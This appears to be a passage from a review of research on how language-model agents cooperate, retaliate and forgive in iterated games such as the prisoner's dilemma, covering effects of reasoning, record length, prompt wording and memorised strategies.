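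*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a more direct test. Two players each choose a quantity, and their joint payoff is highest when both choose 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters raised one player's quantity to 5.625, and the other player, a language model, retaliated by choosing 5. They then cut the first player's quantity to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75. Because 2.5 is less than the first player's fair share, the cut resembles a costly apology. This single sequence can't show whether the model would also have returned to 3.75 if the first player had only gone back to 3.75.

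*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines why a model might fail to return to cooperation. A fairly small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. Before each move, it was given the last ten rounds and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured which strategy the model attributed to its opponent and which move it would choose.

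Reasoning generally improved the model's play, but made it worse against tit-for-tat. The probability that the model would cooperate, which is the best move against tit-for-tat, fell from 71% before it reasoned to 35% afterwards. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. In 95% of the rounds where its reasoning ended with the wrong strategy, it had identified the right one earlier.

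Some of this confusion is unavoidable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection produce identical records, so the model can only tell them apart by cooperating. With the standard payoffs and the 70% chance of another round given in the prompt, trying one round of cooperation is worthwhile if there is at least a 22% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat.

A longer record of past rounds can also make it harder for models to return to cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% of the time with 80.

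When Liu and colleagues replaced the record with invented cooperative rounds of the same length, much of the cooperation returned. This means that the defections in the record, not just its length, caused much of the decline. A short record acts as a form of forgiveness because old defections soon disappear from it. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits also increased its cooperation by 15–79 percentage points in the four games when it saw 80 rounds.

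### Prompt wording and familiar strategies

Instructions about a player's goals have large effects on cooperation. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, two GPT-4 players told to be fair cooperated almost all the time. The rate fell below 20% when one was told to be selfish and below 10% when both were. Smaller changes, such as the language of the game, can also matter. According to *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o tended to cooperate more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

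Wording is unlikely to explain all the differences between models. Affonso gave every model the same rules and labelled the moves with random letters, but cooperation still varied widely. But Affonso did not test other cover stories or goals at scale, so the models' ranking might change with a different prompt.

The models' familiarity with published strategies is harder to rule out as an explanation. The cooperative and neutral programs in Willis and colleagues' 2025 study mostly resembled tit-for-tat. Even when the prompt described a trade negotiation, the models identified the game's structure and proposed strategies from game theory. But when there were errors, the trade description raised the payoff between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs from 2.07 to 2.51, so it affected how the model applied what it had learned.

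Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that uncertain match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. But a model can apply a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat in any match. Their better evidence against memorisation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but only 2% when the chance was 75%. Tit-for-tat alone would not produce that change. GPT-4o mini, which presumably knew the same strategies, cooperated 96% of the time in the shorter matches.

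*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how closely models follow standard strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano each departed from the closest strategy in about 21% of rounds. The paper treats these departures as errors, but some may have followed a more complicated rule.

Researchers could test for a memorised rule by telling a model the error rate, varying that rate, and recording how often the model forgives. A model that repeats tit-for-tat would respond the same way at every rate, while one that allows for accidents should forgive more as accidents become more common. None of these studies ran that test.
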